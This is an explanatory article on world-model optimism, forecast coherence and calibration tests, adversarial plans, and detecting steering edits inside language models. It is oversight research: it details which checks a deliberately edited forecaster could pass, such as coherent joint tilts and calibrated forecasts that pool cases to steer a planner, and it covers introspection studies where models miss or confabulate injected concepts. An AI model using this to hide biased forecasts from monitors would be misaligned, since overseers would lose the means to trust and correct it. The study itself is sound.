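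The planner would probably have made some errors even without reward guidance, because Ni and colleagues tested it on robots whose physics differed from those in its training data. Jeon and colleagues describe a more general trade-off, in which a small α keeps the plan close to familiar behaviour, while a large α raises the plan's score but can make it infeasible. In their maze tests, the best α depended on how far the goal lay from the usual route.

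### Why a gloomy forecast can survive

So far, optimism has only caused harm, but it could help with a problem that affects any system whose choices determine what data it collects. Suppose a contractor's usual concrete supplier delivers on time 80% of the time, and the contractor has never tried a second supplier. If the model gives the second supplier a 60% chance of being on time when the true chance is 90%, the contractor will never use it, and so will never collect data showing that the 60% is wrong. This can happen even if the model's forecasts for the usual supplier are perfectly calibrated.

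If the model were too optimistic about the second supplier, giving it 90% when the true figure was 60%, the contractor would try it, see late deliveries and switch back. Mistaken optimism about an untried option tends to lead to a test that exposes the error, but mistaken pessimism can last indefinitely because it discourages that test.

Control theorists call this the *closed-loop identification* problem. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Mandl in 1974 and by Borkar and Varaiya in 1979. A learner commonly fits a model to all the data so far, chooses the best policy according to that model, collects more data and repeats. Borkar and Varaiya showed that the model can settle on correct forecasts for the actions its policy takes while remaining wrong about the others. The policy then gets exactly the reward the model predicts, but a different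 policy might get more.

Kumar and Becker proposed a solution in 1982, *reward-biased maximum likelihood estimation*. Ordinary fitting chooses the model p under which the observed data are most probable. After t observations, their method instead chooses the model that maximises

α(t) · J(p) + (1/t) · Σ log p(observed result)

where J(p) is the reward that the best policy would earn if p were true. The first term favours models in which high rewards are possible, and the second favours models that fit the data.

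In the supplier example, let J be the on-time rate of the better supplier. Before anyone tries the second supplier, the 60% and 90% models fit the data equally well. J is 0.8 under the 60% model and 0.9 under the 90% model, so even a tiny bias toward higher J selects the 90% model, and the contractor places an order. Suppose that after 100 deliveries in total, 20 have come from the second supplier and 12 of those were on time. The sum of log-probabilities is then 6.2 higher for the 60% model. If α(t) = 1/√t, the bias in favour of the 90% model, multiplied by t to put it on the same scale, is 10 × 0.1 = 1. This is smaller than 6.2, so the 60% model is selected and the contractor returns to the usual supplier.

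The bias must shrink, but not too fast, so Kumar and Becker require α(t) to approach zero while t · α(t) grows without limit. Suppose the second supplier is on time 90% of the time, but its first three deliveries are late. The evidence favours the 60% model by 4.2. With α(t) = 1/√t, the bias, measured on the same scale as the total evidence, keeps growing and overtakes 4.2 after about 1,730 deliveries, so the contractor eventually tries the supplier again. If the bias stopped growing, it might never reach 4.2. Under these conditions, Kumar and Becker proved that the model and the policy converge, in the sense of a long-run average, on the true model and an optimal policy.

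### Training a world model to be optimistic

Calculating J(p) for every candidate model is impractical when the model is a large neural network. Mete, Kumar and colleagues found a way to add the same kind of bias to world models such as DreamerV3 and STORM with less computation. These systems already train an *actor*, the part that chooses actions, inside imagined rollouts. When an imagined sequence turns out better than predicted, training makes its actions more probable. The difference between the result and the prediction is the *advantage*, A.

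The new method applies this rule to the environment. It adds to the world model's training loss the term

−α · Σ A · log p(next state | state, action)

together with a small term that keeps the forecasts from becoming too certain. Minimising this loss makes an imagined transition more probable if things went better than expected, just as if the environment had chosen it. This is the same error that Levine warns about, but here the researchers introduce it deliberately and keep it weak. They set α to 0.0001, and the model still trains on real data, which pulls its forecasts back toward the truth. With α at 0.1, performance on a pole-balancing task was poor. The method is a form of training, not an internal edit.

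On 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play each, DreamerV3 achieved a mean human-normalised score of 97.45% and the optimistic version 152.68%, where 0% is random play and 100% is the level of a human player. Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 54 of the 55 points of difference. The optimistic version had a higher average score in 14 games, a lower one in 11, and tied in one.

| | DreamerV3 | Optimistic version |
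| --- | --- | --- |
| Krull, mean score | 8,320 | 16,816 |
| Krull, median score | 8,955 | 7,215 |
| Up N Down, mean score | 24,954 | 91,717 |
| Up N Down, median score | 14,185 | 51,325 |

In Krull, the mean doubled while the median fell, so the gain must have come from a few very high scores. In Up N Down, the improvement was more consistent. The optimistic version of STORM gained much less overall, from 75.9% to 80.7%.

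Better evidence for the theory comes from games where rewards are rare, since a system most needs to explore in those games. In Private Eye, the optimistic DreamerV3 scored almost twice as much as the original even after 40 million steps. In Freeway, STORM scored nothing and its optimistic version averaged 6.4, though a human scores about 30. In Montezuma's Revenge, optimism led to the same score with less play.

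Kumar and Becker's proof doesn't cover this method, because the proof requires α to shrink toward zero and Mete and colleagues kept α constant in their main experiments. They acknowledge that a constant α is probably too simple and that they haven't yet analysed whether the method converges. Their results are also game scores, which don't measure how much the loss changed the model's forecasts.

Accidental optimism might help in a similar way. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues, 2020) found that when several world models learned from the same recorded data, the more accurate ones usually led to better control. When each model collected its own data, their ranking changed. One design averaged 731 on a walking task after learning from the pooled data, but 251 after collecting its own. The researchers speculate that some errors make a model optimistic, which leads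 it to more useful experiences. Their follow-up gives this little support, because the model that made the most optimistic predictions about unfamiliar, high-reward situations performed poorly, while the two best performers were pessimistic.

### Correcting for the optimism

A planner can use an optimistic model and still avoid overestimating its reward, if it subtracts a penalty for every unlikely piece of good luck. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, derive such a penalty. For a single step with a positive reward r, true probabilities p and the model's probabilities q, the corrected reward is

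log r + log(p/q)

If the model overestimates an outcome's probability, p/q is below 1 and the second term is negative. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, for any model, the average corrected reward under the model never exceeds the logarithm of the true average reward. A plan that scores well after the correction must therefore also do well in reality.

For example, a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise has a true average of 1.9. The table shows what different models would predict for this gamble, with the corrected score converted back from logarithms.

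| Model's chance of winning | Average reward the model predicts | Value after the correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (true) | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 53% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

If the alternative is a certain payment of 5, a planner that uses either optimistic model's forecasts without correction will gamble, while one that uses the corrected values will always take the payment. The 53% model gives the most accurate corrected value, even though its forecast of a win is more than five times the true probability. It is the optimum that Eysenbach and colleagues derive, which multiplies each outcome's probability by its reward and rescales the results to sum to 1. Over many steps, the simple version of the correction can underestimate the true reward even when the model is optimal.

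In a small grid world with random movement, the method reached good policies faster than a standard learner that had a perfect model. The method's optimistic model had learned to predict that random movements would tend to lead toward the goal. The researchers tested the resulting policies under the true rules, so the improvement was real. They also tried an earlier method that uses a similar optimistic model but leaves out the logarithm of the reward. In a small test with gusts of wind, that method selected a risky strategy with a lower average reward.

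The guarantee is harder to keep in larger problems. The correction requires the true probabilities, which are unknown, so the method estimates p/q with a classifier trained to tell real transitions from imagined ones. The proof holds only if this classifier is perfect. In simulated robot tasks, the correction also reduced performance because it penalised the policy for exploring. The researchers therefore removed it from the policy's reward in those tasks and kept only the optimistic way of training the model. This version matched a strong existing method on three movement tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks, but it had no guarantee against overestimating rewards. In one task, the model predicted that a puck would slide toward the robot's gripper before the gripper had touched it.

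### Preferences written as predictions

*Active inference*, a theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, represents preferences as predictions by design. In this theory, an animal that needs a body temperature of about 37°C has a model that gives a high probability to sensing 37°C. If it senses 35°C, it can reduce the mismatch by changing its beliefs or by moving somewhere warmer. The theory explains movement similarly. To pick up a cup, the brain predicts the sensations of a hand at the cup, and the muscles move until the prediction comes true. For this to work, the brain must temporarily give less weight to the evidence that the hand hasn't moved yet.

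Such a prediction starts out false, but the body can usually make it true. The same approach would fail for the weather, which the body can't change. Active inference therefore needs a way to distinguish outcomes an agent can bring about from those it can only wait for.

Modern versions do this by keeping two sets of probabilities, one for what each plan would lead to and one for which outcomes the agent prefers. The planner favours plans for which the two are close, and plans that would reduce its uncertainty. In the earlier example, suppose the preferences give 57% to receiving 10, 35% to receiving 5 and 8% to losing 10. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predicted outcomes from these preferences is 1.05 for the safe action and 2.03 for the gamble, so the planner takes the safe action. Its forecast of winning the gamble stays at 10%.

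Defenders of active inference argue that it explains perception and action with a single principle. They also point out that curiosity follows from the same calculation as pursuing goals, so the designer doesn't need to add a separate reward for exploring. Sceptics can reply that any reward can be rewritten as the logarithm of a probability, as Levine's exp(r) does, so active inference may mostly change the notation. For a planner who relies on the forecasts, keeping them separate from the preferences matters more than the notation. Anyone who mistook the preferences for a forecast would think the gamble had a 57% chance of paying 10.

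### When a planner can afford optimism

Optimism is useful only if the model can find out when it was wrong. The driving systems learned from fixed recordings, so they couldn't learn from their own crashes, and their optimism did harm without any benefit. The Atari systems kept learning as they played, so they could correct forecasts that were too optimistic. Even then, feedback can be too slow if the optimism concerns rare disasters. If a crane has a 1% chance of failing on each lift and the model predicts 0.1%, there is about a 50% chance that the first 69 lifts will all succeed, which would seem to confirm the model's estimate.

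The mistakes must also do little harm compared with the value of what the planner can learn from them. A contractor can try an unknown supplier on a footpath, where a late delivery would delay the work by a day, and use the result to guide hundreds of later orders. Trying the same supplier for the bridge's main span would be reckless, however much the contractor learned. A small bias is also safer than a large one, because it can decide between options that the evidence leaves open without outweighing strong evidence that an option is bad.

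A planner can use a more optimistic model if it corrects for the optimism, as in Eysenbach and colleagues' method. A simpler option is to keep two models, an optimistic one to suggest what to try next and an unbiased one to supply the forecasts that people use to set budgets and safety margins. This suggestion follows from the argument here, not from an experiment.

In Kumar and Becker's method, the main safeguard is that the bias counts for less as observations accumulate. A steering vector of fixed strength lacks this safeguard. If engineers use one to add 1 to the log-odds that the second supplier will be on time, the forecast will still be too high after a thousand deliveries, unless they remove the edit or retrain the model with it in place.

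## Can a planner tell from the forecasts and their outcomes?

Someone who sees only a model's forecasts and their outcomes can detect a constant shift, but this may take dozens or even hundreds of outcomes. Checking the forecasts against each other is quicker and reveals some edits, but an edit can make every forecast wrong and still leave them fully consistent with each other. Checks on the plans themselves are also possible, though they are better at catching impossible predictions than predictions of plausible good luck.

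### Forecasts that contradict each other

Suppose a model gives a bridge a 60% chance of opening on time and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of opening late. Someone who bet at those odds would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bridge opens on time and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it opens late. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 either way. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is a *Dutch book*. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a set of forecasts allows no Dutch book exactly when the forecasts are *coherent*, meaning a single probability distribution could have produced them all. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. A planner can calculate this without waiting for any outcomes.

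The simplest coherence test checks whether the forecasts for success and failure add up to 100%, so it misses a shift toward good outcomes. If an edit adds 1 to the log-odds of success, it subtracts 1 from the log-odds of failure. Forecasts of 50% and 50% then become 73% and 27%, which still add up to 100%. The paired questions in *OptimismBench* also miss this shift.

A planner may be able to detect the shift by asking about several events at once. The table shows forecasts under two kinds of edit for two bridges, each with an independent 50% chance of opening on time.

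| Question | No edit | Each answer shifted by 1 | All outcomes tilted together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge A on time | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| Bridge B on time | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| Both on time | 25% | 48% | 53% |
| At least one on time | 75% | 89% | 93% |

When the edit shifts each answer separately, the model forecasts a 73% chance that each bridge opens on time and a 48% chance that both do, although 0.73 × 0.73 is 0.53. These forecasts could all be right if the two bridges' delays were related, so the planner has to ask another question to find a contradiction, such as how likely bridge B is to open on time if bridge A does. The edited model would give 73%, which implies that the chance of both is 53%, not 48%.

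A planner could also ask for the probability of "at least one". For any two events, the separate probabilities must add up to the same total as the probabilities of "both" and "at least one". Here the totals are 146% and 137%. A bettor could exploit the difference for a guaranteed profit of about 2.4 cents per dollar staked.

A constant upward shift always makes the first total at least as large as the second, because the shifted probability, plotted against the original one, is a curve that bends downward everywhere. On such a curve, if two pairs of original probabilities have the same total, the pair that is closer together has a shifted total at least as large as the other's. A downward shift has the opposite effect. Random inconsistencies would go in both directions, so a planner could average the gap over many pairs of events to see whether one total tends to be larger. This method follows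 from the formula, but no one has tested it on a steered model.

No coherence test can detect the edit in the last column. That edit multiplies the probability of each combination of outcomes by e (about 2.72) for every bridge that opens on time, then rescales. The result is a proper probability distribution, so all forecasts taken from it are consistent with one another. Editing the sampling can have the same effect. If someone discards the simulated building seasons in which the steel comes late, forecasts counted from the remaining seasons will still be coherent. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, even a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be coherent.

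### Contradictions without an edit

Unedited models also contradict themselves, so a contradiction is weak evidence of an edit. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models against ten rules. The simpler rules require that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, that two wordings of the same question get the same answer, and that an event is no more likely than something it implies. Other rules link three or four forecasts, as in the bridge example. A language model generated the sets of related questions from prediction markets and news stories.

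The researchers scored each set of answers by the profit a bettor could guarantee in a market with a logarithmic scoring rule. They counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. Giving an event 50% and its opposite 60% scores about 0.01. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the rule about opposites on 58% of the sets based on prediction markets. It failed the product rule on 41% of those sets and on 66% of the sets based on news.

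By the same formula, the shifted bridge forecasts score only about 0.0035 on the product rule and 0.006 on the rule about "both" and "at least one". They would pass both checks, even though the edit raised a 50% forecast to 73%. A planner would need to average the scores over many questions instead of counting failures.

More recent models differ widely in how much guaranteed profit their forecasts allow. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models a stock's last 60 days of returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. They asked 14 such questions about each stock, each in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit was about 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy differed much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216 for all 15 models. The 2.4 cents from the bridge example would stand out in a model like GPT-OSS-120B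 but not in one like Mistral Small. This comparison is rough because the guaranteed profit depends on which questions the planner asks.

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. An edited model that saw all the questions together might also give answers that agree with each other but are still too high, so it is better to ask each question in a separate session. Andrews and Sarkar also added irrelevant notes to the prompt, and "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" caused one of the largest increases in incoherence. The planner should therefore keep the wording the same and compare the results with those of an unedited copy of the model.

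Making an edited model coherent would not necessarily make it accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that also answers related questions and adjusts its forecasts to remove contradictions among them. This made it more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules. In the bridge example, the same kind of adjustment would remove the contradiction by lowering each bridge's forecast from 73% to 71%, which would still be 21 points too high.

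Some evidence links coherence with accuracy. Among the models that Paleka and colleagues compared, violations of the product rule correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from prediction markets. Andrews reports in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that training models on the outcomes of forecasts reduced their incoherence, even though coherence was not the target. But these results concern differences between models and the effects of training. An internal edit, such as the joint tilt, can make forecasts worse without making them less coherent.

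### How many outcomes does it take?

Outcomes can reveal an edit even when the forecasts are coherent. The most direct method is to keep an unedited copy of the model, record both forecasts for each event, and see which model gave the actual outcomes a higher probability. Suppose the copy gives a bridge a 50% chance of opening on time and the edited model gives it 73%. If the bridge opens late, the evidence favours the copy by 50 to 27, or about 1.9 to 1. If it opens on time, the evidence favours the edited model by 73 to 50, or about 1.5 to 1. Dividing the copy's probability for each outcome by the edited model's, and multiplying the results over many bridges, gives the *likelihood ratio*.

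It is easier to add logarithms. If the copy's forecast p is correct and the edited forecast is q, each outcome adds an average of

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

to the logarithm of the ratio in the copy's favour. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. For the evidence to reach 20 to 1, the total must reach ln(20), which is about 3. The planner therefore needs roughly

n ≈ ln(20)/KL

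outcomes. For a true probability of 50% and a shift of 1, the divergence is 0.12, so n is about 25.

| True probability | Shift of 1 | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25 | 97 | 385 |
| 90% | 86 | 304 | 1,140 |
| 99% | 820 | 2,830 | 10,500 |

Halving a small shift means about four times as many outcomes are needed to detect it. A contractor who works on ten bridges a year would need about 38 years to detect a shift of 0.25, even if every bridge had a 50% chance.

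A smaller shift takes longer to detect but costs less per decision, so the total loss before detection can be about the same. For the contractor in the earlier example, who chose between a $100,000 bridge job and a certain payment of random size, a shift of 1 costs about $2,700 per decision and a shift of 0.25 costs about $190. By the time the evidence reaches 20 to 1, the expected total loss is about $67,000 for the larger shift and $74,000 for the smaller one.

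These numbers of outcomes are averages, and the number a planner actually needs can vary widely by chance. With a shift of 1, the ratio will exceed 20 to 1 after 25 bridges only if at least 13 open late, which has a 50% chance. For a 90% chance of reaching 20 to 1, the planner needs about 70 bridges. The calculation also assumes that the outcomes are independent. If all the bridges depend on the same wet spring, the planner may learn little more from 25 late openings than from one.

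The unedited copy doesn't have to be perfect, but the test is slower if it isn't. If the true probability is 60%, the copy gives 50% and the edited model gives 73%, it takes about 150 outcomes, instead of 25, to reach 20 to 1. If the edited forecasts are closer to the truth, the evidence will favour them, as it should. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a theorem about a test of this kind. If one of two forecasters knows the true process and the other doesn't, either the test identifies the informed one or their forecasts are close.

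A planner doesn't have to decide in advance how many outcomes to collect. With ordinary tests, checking after every outcome and stopping as soon as the result looks significant produces too many false alarms. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) avoids this problem by using *e-values*, measures of evidence that remain valid whenever the tester stops. The likelihood ratio has the same property. If the edited forecasts are correct, the chance that the ratio will ever reach 20 to 1 against them is at most 1 in 20.

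Arnold and colleagues' own tests measure calibration directly, so they don't need an unedited copy. But a calibration test that pools all the forecasts can miss a wish. Suppose an edit adds 1 to the log-odds when the client is the city and subtracts 1 when the client is the ferry company. Among bridges with an edited forecast of 70%, 46% of the city's and 86% of the ferry company's will open on time. With equal numbers of each, the average is 66%, which looks like a small error. The planner has to separate the forecasts by client to see the problem. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) also warns that biases can cancel out in a summary, and suggests using e-values to see how calibration changes over time.

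All of this assumes that the forecasts did not influence the outcomes the planner sees. The planner also cannot use outcomes to correct a forecast about an action that nobody tries.

### Passing a calibration test without being honest

Even a perfect calibration record does not show that a forecaster knows anything. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that someone who knows nothing about the weather can eventually be calibrated, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts partly at random. Sandroni and others extended this result by showing that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that uses only the forecasts made and the outcomes observed, so long as the test rarely rejects someone who knows the true probabilities (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009, *A nonmanipulable test*).

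Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. It requires the forecaster's complete theory, including what they would have predicted after sequences of outcomes that never happened. In principle, a planner could get some of this information from a model by giving it invented histories. But for any finite list of ways the data might arise, an ignorant forecaster can find a strategy that will very probably pass the test, whichever of them produced the data.

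These strategies require adapting forecasts to past outcomes. A steering vector of fixed strength doesn't do this, so the theorems don't show that it can avoid detection. A constant upward shift will eventually fail a calibration test, but a result from Jain and Perchet (2024) suggests that a more selective edit might pass. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* studies a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and wants to influence a planner but must remain calibrated. It proves that, in the long run, such a forecaster can depart from the truth only by merging cases with different probabilities and reporting their average.

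Calibrated forecasts can still reflect the forecaster's wishes. Suppose half of all bridges have an 80% chance of opening on time and half have a 40% chance. The road contractor can earn $100,000 if a bridge is ready or take another job for a guaranteed $60,000, so the contractor waits for the bridge whenever the forecast is at least 60%. A forecaster who wants the contractor to wait can give every bridge 60%. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the contractor waits every time and earns $60,000 on average. With honest forecasts, the contractor would wait only for the 80% bridges and earn $70,000 on average.

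Jain and Perchet also prove that a planner who follows calibrated forecasts will do at least as well in the long run as one who always takes the same action. That protects the contractor from doing worse than $60,000, but not from losing the other $10,000. The contractor could detect the loss with an unedited copy of the model, whose Brier score would be 0.20 instead of 0.24. The likelihood ratio would reach 20 to 1 after about 35 bridges.

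### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

The projects a planner chooses can keep turning out worse than the model predicted even if the model is unedited and its errors average zero, so these disappointments alone don't show that it was edited. Suppose ten plans are each worth $50,000, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of $10,000. The highest of the ten estimates will average about $65,000. A planner who picks that plan earns $50,000, about $15,000 less than predicted on average. The shortfall tends to grow as the planner compares more plans. With 100 plans, the highest estimate will average about $75,000, so the average shortfall is about $25,000.

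Smith and Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. A plan can look best because it is good or because the model has overestimated it, so choosing the highest estimate favours overestimates. They recommend moving each estimate toward what is typical for plans of that kind, and moving less reliable estimates further. In this example, the adjusted estimates would all be $50,000. If the planner adjusted the estimates correctly and outcomes still fell short of them on average, that would suggest some other problem, such as an edit.

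A simpler test is to try a few plans chosen at random. The optimizer's curse doesn't affect these plans, because the planner did not choose them for their high estimates. An edit that adds $15,000 to every plan would still produce a $15,000 gap between predictions and results. Choosing plans at random also helps when comparing an edited model with an unedited copy. If both make random errors and the planner chooses the plans that the edited model rates highest, the edited model will tend to overestimate those plans. It will then look worse than the copy even if the edit did no harm.

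### When more planning makes the plan worse

This problem can be severe for search algorithms, because they repeatedly adjust a plan to improve its predicted result. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, compare this to adjusting an image until a classifier is confident that it shows a cat. The image may end up as a meaningless mosaic that exploits the classifier's errors. They call a plan *adversarial* if the world model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when carried out.

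The researchers tested a common algorithm, the *cross-entropy method*. It generates 300 random sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, generates 300 more that resemble those 30, and repeats. The researchers carried out the current plan after each of 30 rounds to see whether it worked. In one task, a simulated agent had to get through a door in a wall. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the results predicted by the model kept improving. After 60 rounds, success was down to 28%. The algorithm's final plan failed on 64 of the 122 problems that it had solved at some point.

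How often the final plan failed a problem that an earlier one had solved varied widely. These are some of the results for the cross-entropy method, along with the effect of a repair that the researchers propose:

| World model and task | Solved problems that the final plan failed | Final success without the repair | Final success with the repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO-WM, wall | 52% | 39% | 76% |
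| LeWM, robot arm reaching | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| LeWM, moving a cube | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, wall | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| JEPA-WM, pushing a block | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, maze | 0% | 100% | 92% |

A planner could not reliably identify the adversarial plans from the model's predictions. The *AUROC* is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Detection based on a plan's predicted result had an AUROC of 0.51 on DINO-WM's wall task and 0.55 on LeWM's cube task. Measures of how unusual the predicted states looked reached at most 0.63. The search had already selected plans whose predicted futures looked successful, so the good and bad plans looked much the same.

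The fix is a *round-trip check*, which infers the actions from the predicted states and compares them with the plan. In the earlier plan, one crew that lays 5 metres of deck a week finishes 80 metres in ten weeks. That much deck would take 1.6 crews, but the plan has only one. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer actions from pairs of states. During the search, they penalised plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. Each prediction in these world models covers five actions, and many combinations of actions lead to the same state, so they compared only the sum of the five.

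Training the network took 4.5 minutes for DINO-WM's wall task and 15 minutes for LeWM's cube task, and the check added 0.2% and 3.1% to the planning time. The check helped mainly where adversarial plans were common. Where they were rare, it brought no significant improvement, and success fell in some tasks, so the researchers recommend testing a planner on about 50 problems before deciding whether to use the check. Planning again during the task also reduced the problem. When the agent could make a second plan on the wall task, success was 88% without the check and 89% with it.

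Much of the failure on DINO-WM's wall task came from an error in the training data. The recorded positions showed the agent moving only half as far as it did in the images, so the model underestimated the effect of the agent's actions, and the search exploited this error. Retraining the model with corrected positions raised the success rate to 82%. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem that arises without a long search. Given a known outcome, the models sometimes ranked a slightly different action above the one that had produced it, and carrying out the higher-ranked action led further from that outcome.

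### Other ways to find an impossible plan

Other methods look for predictions that do not fit the way the world normally changes. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) trained a network on real pairs of consecutive states. Given the current state and a predicted next state, the network estimates how far the prediction is from a state that could really follow. The AUROC for separating accurate from inaccurate predictions was 0.80 in a task with a wall and 0.69 in a maze. These scores are better than those Tian and colleagues found, but *MEND* tested ordinary predictions, not ones a planner had selected because they looked successful.

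They also tried to detect errors by inferring the action from the two states, but this did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.49). Even the wrong predictions usually matched the action. This is consistent with the success of the round-trip check, which penalised mismatches during a search that would otherwise exploit them and did not have to classify finished predictions.

An older method, from *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2023), tests a diffusion planner's finished plan by adding noise to it and letting the model remove the noise. The distance between the result and the original plan is called the *restoration gap*. The model should restore a feasible plan fairly closely, because it has learned from similar ones, but change an impossible plan much more. In a maze, plans that passed through walls did have larger gaps, but this is the only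 kind of impossible plan for which the researchers showed the difference directly. Using a network's estimate of the gap to guide planning raised the average score on two block-stacking tasks from 49 to 58. As the planning budget grew, however, the guided planner produced adversarial plans that exploited the estimate, and the researchers had to add another penalty to limit them.

In *action gating*, a separate model checks the first few steps of each plan before the planner chooses one. In *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on recorded behaviour. It predicts where each of the first ten actions should lead and compares this with the state in the plan. The planner discards the 20% of plans with the largest mismatches and penalises the rest in proportion to the size of their mismatch. When the researchers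 shuffled the actions in part of a real recording, the mismatch located the altered part with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99. On 18 tasks, gating raised the average score from 95.6 to 97.7, and each decision took 6.8% longer. In a maze, the researchers gave the planner 500 candidate plans, which made it more likely to choose an impossible one. Without gating, it sometimes chose routes through walls, and gating suppressed these.

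### Would these checks catch a deliberate edit?

None of these studies edited a model to favour an outcome, so their methods are untested against deliberate edits. The methods target errors in the model and the way a search exploits those errors, but what they measure still suggests which edits they could detect.

An edit that made one crew appear to lay 8 metres of deck a week should be easy to detect, because real crews lay 5. An edit that made the spring appear dry would be much harder to detect, because dry springs happen and the crew's progress would match the weather. Alrasheed and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their method can't distinguish a correct prediction from an error that turns one possible future into another. It also can't tell whether the model gives a possible future too high a probability, because it examines one prediction at a time.

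How well the checks work also depends on which model the edit affects. The round-trip check, MEND and action gating use separate networks trained on real data, and an edit to the world model would not change those networks. The restoration gap uses the diffusion planner. If the same edit were active while the planner restored a plan, it could also push the restored plan toward the outcome the edit favours, and the gap might stay small.

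Action gating examines only the first ten steps of a plan, so it would miss an edit whose effects appeared later. An edit to the starting state, such as one that adds 20 metres of nonexistent deck, could also escape every check that compares consecutive predicted states, because no step in the plan would contain an impossible jump.

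## Can the edit be detected inside the model?

Language models can sometimes report that someone has altered their activations, but without special training they usually miss the change. Training can make them much better at detecting it, but it has also made them easier to steer. A separate monitor that reads the activations can catch an edit if it is set to watch the right direction. Comparing the model with an unedited copy on the same input is simpler and more reliable, but it requires access to such a copy. Nearly all the experiments inject a word or concept, such as "bread" or "justice", and none tests whether a model can report an edit to a probability forecast.

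### Asking a model about injected thoughts

Most of this work builds on *concept injection*, a test that Lindsey (2026) describes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in 2025. Lindsey made steering vectors for 50 random words. He told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. In some trials, he added a word's vector at one layer while the model answered. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word. The order matters because a model that had already mentioned the word could infer the injection from its own text.

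Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one. Lindsey also added the vectors while the model answered unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". The vectors did not make it answer "yes" more often, so a general bias toward "yes" does not explain the result.

In many trials, the model plainly failed to detect the injection. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the vector. A forecasting model would usually get no warning of an edit either.

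An edit can make a model claim that it intended a word someone else inserted. In one example, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's earlier answer, where it made no sense, and the model responded that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for bread into the activations before that word, the model responded that it had meant to write it. An edited forecaster asked whether it meant to write "85%" might likewise answer yes, because the edit that produced the figure could also make it look intended.

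### Detecting a change without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on two very large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of usable answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%, with no false alarms in 80 trials. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should at least resemble it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is.

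Some of the reports are also unreliable. At one of the settings where Qwen detected injections well, steering led it to claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. In smaller models, steering can also make "yes" a more likely answer to unrelated questions. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that steering Llama-3.1-8B raised the log-odds of "yes" by almost the same amount whether they asked about an injected thought or about the Moon being made of green cheese. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

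Small models did much better on a question that a bias toward answering "yes" cannot affect. When Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of five sentences and asked which one, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right about 88% of the time at the best setting, compared with 20% for guessing. But the question assumes that an injection has taken place, so it cannot be used to detect whether one has.

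### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model's activations can contain evidence of an edit that is missing from its answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a steering vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection, so it had to rely on traces in its stored activations. They measured the probability of "yes" rather than collecting answers. This probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so almost every answer would have been "no".

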